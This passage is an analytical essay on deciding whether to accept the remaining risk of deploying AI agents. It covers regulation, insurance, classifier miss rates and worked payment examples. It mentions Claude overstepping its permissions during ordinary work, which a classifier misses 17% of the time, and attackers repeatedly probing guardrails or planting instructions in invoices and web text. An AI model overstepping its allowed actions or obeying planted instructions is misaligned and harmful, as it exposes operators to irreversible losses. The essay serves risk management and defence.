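Dayos, a Singapore automation company, combines several of these in one agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample later. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It takes no action on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

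Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If an impostor gets a password reset and copies data while logged in, resetting the password again doesn't undo the copying. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, but that doesn't help if the user is the impostor. Dayos may have identity checks that IMDA doesn't describe. Even so, a team should consider what an action makes possible as well as whether it can reverse the action.

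Instead of using an agent or doing the work by hand, an organization may be able to use ordinary software with fixed steps. ASD's ACSC suggests considering whether to drop a low-value process altogether. How much to spend on reducing a risk depends on how much risk remains. A control that halves an expected harm of $85,000 a month is worth up to $42,500 a month, but the same control is worth at most $2,500 a month if the expected harm is $5,000 a month.

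Contracts can transfer part of a loss. IMDA advises organisations to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A liability cap can leave the customer with most of the loss. If a vendor limits its liability to a year's fees of £24,000 and a leak costs £1 million, the customer still loses £976,000.

Insurance is most useful for losses that are rare but too large to absorb. If a company has a 1% chance each year of losing £5 million, its expected annual loss is £50,000, and an insurer would normally charge more than that. Paying £70,000 a year could still be sensible if the loss would bankrupt the company, but a much richer company would do better on average to keep the risk. However, to set the premium, the insurer needs the same probability that operators struggle to estimate. One breach at a shared vendor could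 also bring claims from hundreds of customers at once, so insurers may limit or exclude such losses.

Contracts and insurance payments cannot retrieve leaked records or restore a patient's health. IMDA also holds the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for the agent's actions, whatever vendors have promised.

A named person should decide whether to accept a risk and record the decision. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft internal reports, makes the owner of each use accountable for it and has a separate team advise on risks and controls. This division is sensible because someone who wants to launch an agent has a reason to underestimate its risk.

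### What the rules ask for

Four texts differ in how they treat the acceptance of remaining risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's risk management requirements for high-risk systems. The other three are ISO 14971, IMDA's framework and the 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies.

| Text | Test | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
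| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk must be acceptable, for each hazard and overall, after design has reduced risks as far as technically feasible | What level is acceptable |
| ISO 14971 | Overall residual risk must be acceptable in relation to the device's benefits | The criteria and the acceptable level |
| Singapore's framework | None, but it lists factors that raise or lower risk | Whether the residual risk is tolerable |
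| Australian and partner guidance | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Which tasks are low-risk |

Under Article 9, a provider can't simply accept a risk that it could have designed out, but how far this duty goes is debatable. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets it using a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test would be easier to apply, but a court might be stricter, because the article refers to technical feasibility and never mentions cost.

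Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand. This prevents a provider from measuring a miss rate first and then declaring it good enough, but the provider still chooses the threshold. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the Act, requires objective criteria for acceptability but specifies no acceptable levels, so it also leaves that choice to the provider. Germany's consultation on the draft ran until 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body's listing (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

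This is especially awkward for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, for which the Act has no numerical thresholds, as Teichmann points out. Teichmann expects developers, standards bodies and regulators to make the value judgements, but does not include the people affected. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, which examined an earlier version of the Act, called the European Commission's approach to acceptability unworkable. It argued for weighing costs against benefits, more guidance from regulators and more involvement of stakeholders.

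Read literally, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information for users. A risk with no known control might then be exempt from the acceptability test, although such risks need it most. Teichmann reaches the more sensible conclusion that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if its residual risk stays unacceptable despite the best available measures.

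Providers don't have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many office agents will probably never count as high-risk.

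ISO 14971 gives benefits a more explicit role by requiring manufacturers to weigh every device's overall residual risk against the benefits of its intended use (Outsourced Pharma, 2021). A draft of ISO's companion guidance, quoted in Pharma Intelligence's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*, also allows benefits to justify an individual risk that fails the manufacturer's criteria if further control isn't practicable, and calls for objective evidence of the benefit.

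ISO defines benefit as a good effect on a person's health, on patient management or on public health, so saving a hospital money wouldn't count by itself. By this definition, AI Consult has a mixed record, since its trial found better treatment plans but no clear gain in patients' recovery. The ISO standard also leaves decisions about particular patients to clinicians and the patients, which partly answers who may accept the risk.

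IMDA's factors help rank uses of agents by risk, but they don't define how much risk is acceptable. For example, errors in financial transactions do more damage than errors in summaries of internal meetings, and an agent can reschedule a meeting more easily than it can take back an email to a customer.

ASD's ACSC and its partners are stricter about which tasks to give an agent, but their guidance isn't entirely consistent. They advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, yet also recommend that a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions. They evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks anyway. Until standards mature, the agencies recommend putting reversibility and containing damage ahead of efficiency.

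### The dispute over the baseline

These texts don't establish what an operator should compare a control with. Anthropic wrote that whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do otherwise. Someone who would turn off every permission prompt gains a lot of protection, while someone who would carefully check each action may lose some. Willison applies a harsher standard to guardrails that vendors advertise as stopping 95% of attacks, arguing that in web application security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

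Both can be right because they concern different failures. The 17% comes from cases where Claude overstepped during ordinary work. Nobody was looking for actions the classifier would miss, so blocking 83% of these oversteps should prevent roughly 83% of the incidents, provided the missed ones aren't unusually harmful.

Attackers look for attempts that a guardrail will miss. Even if it misses 5% of attempts purely at random, an attacker has a 95% chance of getting past it within 60 tries, and anyone who finds an attack that reliably works can reuse it. A control's value against accidents is the share of harm it prevents, but its value against a determined attacker is the extra time and money the attacker has to spend, which may be very little compared with a large potential gain.

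Even for accidents, comparing a control with current practice shows only whether people should switch, not whether what they were doing before was acceptable. Anthropic describes running Claude Code without permission checks as unsafe in most situations, so an improvement on that could still be unsafe. The comparison also holds only if people don't change how they use the agent. If a team trusts the classifier enough to give the agent six times as much work, a classifier with a 17% miss rate will let through slightly more dangerous actions than the original work would have produced with no classifier.

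Willison's standard is demanding because some attacks on websites have a complete fix, such as the fixed command structure that prevents SQL injection. No such fix exists for a model that reads untrusted text, so no current guardrail would meet the standard, and neither would most human reviewers. Willison advises limiting what an attacker can gain, by avoiding the lethal trifecta, rather than trying to block a higher percentage of attacks.

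The worst possible loss matters for accidents as well. Losing £10,000 every year and having a 1% chance each year of losing £1 million have the same expected loss, but only the £1 million could close a small firm. A guardrail that stops 95% of attacks may be enough for an agent that can only spoil a draft, but far too weak for one that can empty a bank account.

### One agent in two settings

Suppose a company uses the same model and guardrail for two jobs. The figures below are invented to show how the decisions can differ.

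As a research assistant, the agent searches internal reports that every employee may read and writes summaries. It can't use the web, send messages or change files. Employees ask it 5,000 questions a month, and 2% of the answers contain a serious error. If employees catch four-fifths of these errors and each of the remaining 20 causes £100 of harm, the expected harm is £2,000 a month. If each answer saves ten minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour, the agent saves £25,000 a month.

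Most of the agent's failures would be accidental. An outsider's text might end up in a report the agent summarizes, but it could do little except distort the summary. The worst plausible result is a bad business decision, which the company can make less likely by requiring anyone making a major decision to read the original report. The company would bear nearly all of the loss, so a department head can accept the risk.

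The company should accept this risk and monitor it, for example by having someone check 200 answers a month. At a 2% error rate, about four of them would contain a serious error. The chance of finding ten or more at that rate is less than 1%, so ten is a reasonable point at which to reconsider accepting the risk.

In the accounts department, the agent reads invoices that arrive by email and pays them. Anyone can send an invoice, so some failures will be caused deliberately, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse. Without limits, the company could lose everything in the account. Of the 2,000 invoices a month, 1,600 are for less than £200, with an average of £50, and come from suppliers the company already pays. The other 400 are larger or come from new suppliers.

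Automating the 400 payments isn't worth the risk. If a person needs three minutes to check each one, at £25 an hour, automation would save £500 a month. A 0.1% monthly chance of losing £500,000 would cancel that saving. Even at one attack a month, the company would need to run about 3,000 independent test attacks without a success to show that the chance was below 0.1%. A person should therefore approve these payments, working from the original invoice instead of the agent's description, and should confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file.

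The 1,600 small payments are different because fixed rules can limit the loss. Suppose the payment software allows transfers of up to £200, only to approved accounts, with a total limit of £5,000 a day, and someone outside the payment process checks the accounts every five working days. A fraudster who tricked an administrator into approving a false account could take at most £25,000 before the check. If ordinary mistakes cost £400 a month and automation saves £2,000 a month, the company saves money on average unless the monthly chance of that fraud exceeds 6.4%.

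So the company can accept the risk of automating small payments with only a rough estimate of the chance of fraud. Automating large payments isn't justified even if that chance is tiny. The finance director can accept the risk because the money is the company's own. If the agent paid from clients' accounts, the company would need to get the clients' informed agreement or firmly promise to refund them.

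Official guidance supports some caution even with small payments. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, although it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages. The company could have a person approve every payment for the first three months, then automate the small ones only if the agent's error rate is as low as the company assumed.

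### When to reopen the decision

A decision to accept the remaining risk covers only the system and the job that the company assessed. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of the Singapore framework, lists model updates, changes to tools, new domains, worse performance and new regulations as reasons for a review. A minor change to the agent's instructions needs only a light check, while a critical change requires a new risk assessment immediately.

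A new model needs new tests even if its average scores are better, because it may fail on different tasks or attacks than the old one. The operator might not control when the model changes, so its contract with the vendor should require notice of changes.

A new tool can invalidate the reasoning behind an earlier decision to accept risk. Giving web search to the research assistant, which already reads internal reports, would expose it to text written by strangers and might let it send data out. That combination is known as the lethal trifecta, and the department head's acceptance of the risk should be suspended until someone has assessed it.

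A newly reported attack matters most where the decision to accept a risk depends on a guardrail's miss rate. The limit on small payments would still hold if an attack defeated the guardrail, but the team should test whether the attack could also mislead the person who approves large payments. The team should take a near miss in the company's own records as seriously as a published attack.

A new use is the easiest change to overlook because the software may stay the same. If employees start sending the assistant's summaries to clients, errors can harm those clients, although only the company agreed to accept that risk. If managers use the assistant to rank job applicants in Europe, it could become a high-risk system under the AI Act.

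Small changes can also accumulate. Someone who doubles the daily payment limit twice, each time for a good reason, raises the worst loss from £25,000 to £100,000. To prevent this, the company could require the finance director's approval for any increase beyond a set total. It should also set an expiry date for each decision, since attackers can improve while the agent stays the same. During a review, the agent can go back to preparing payments for a person to send, which would cost the company about £2,000 a month in staff time.
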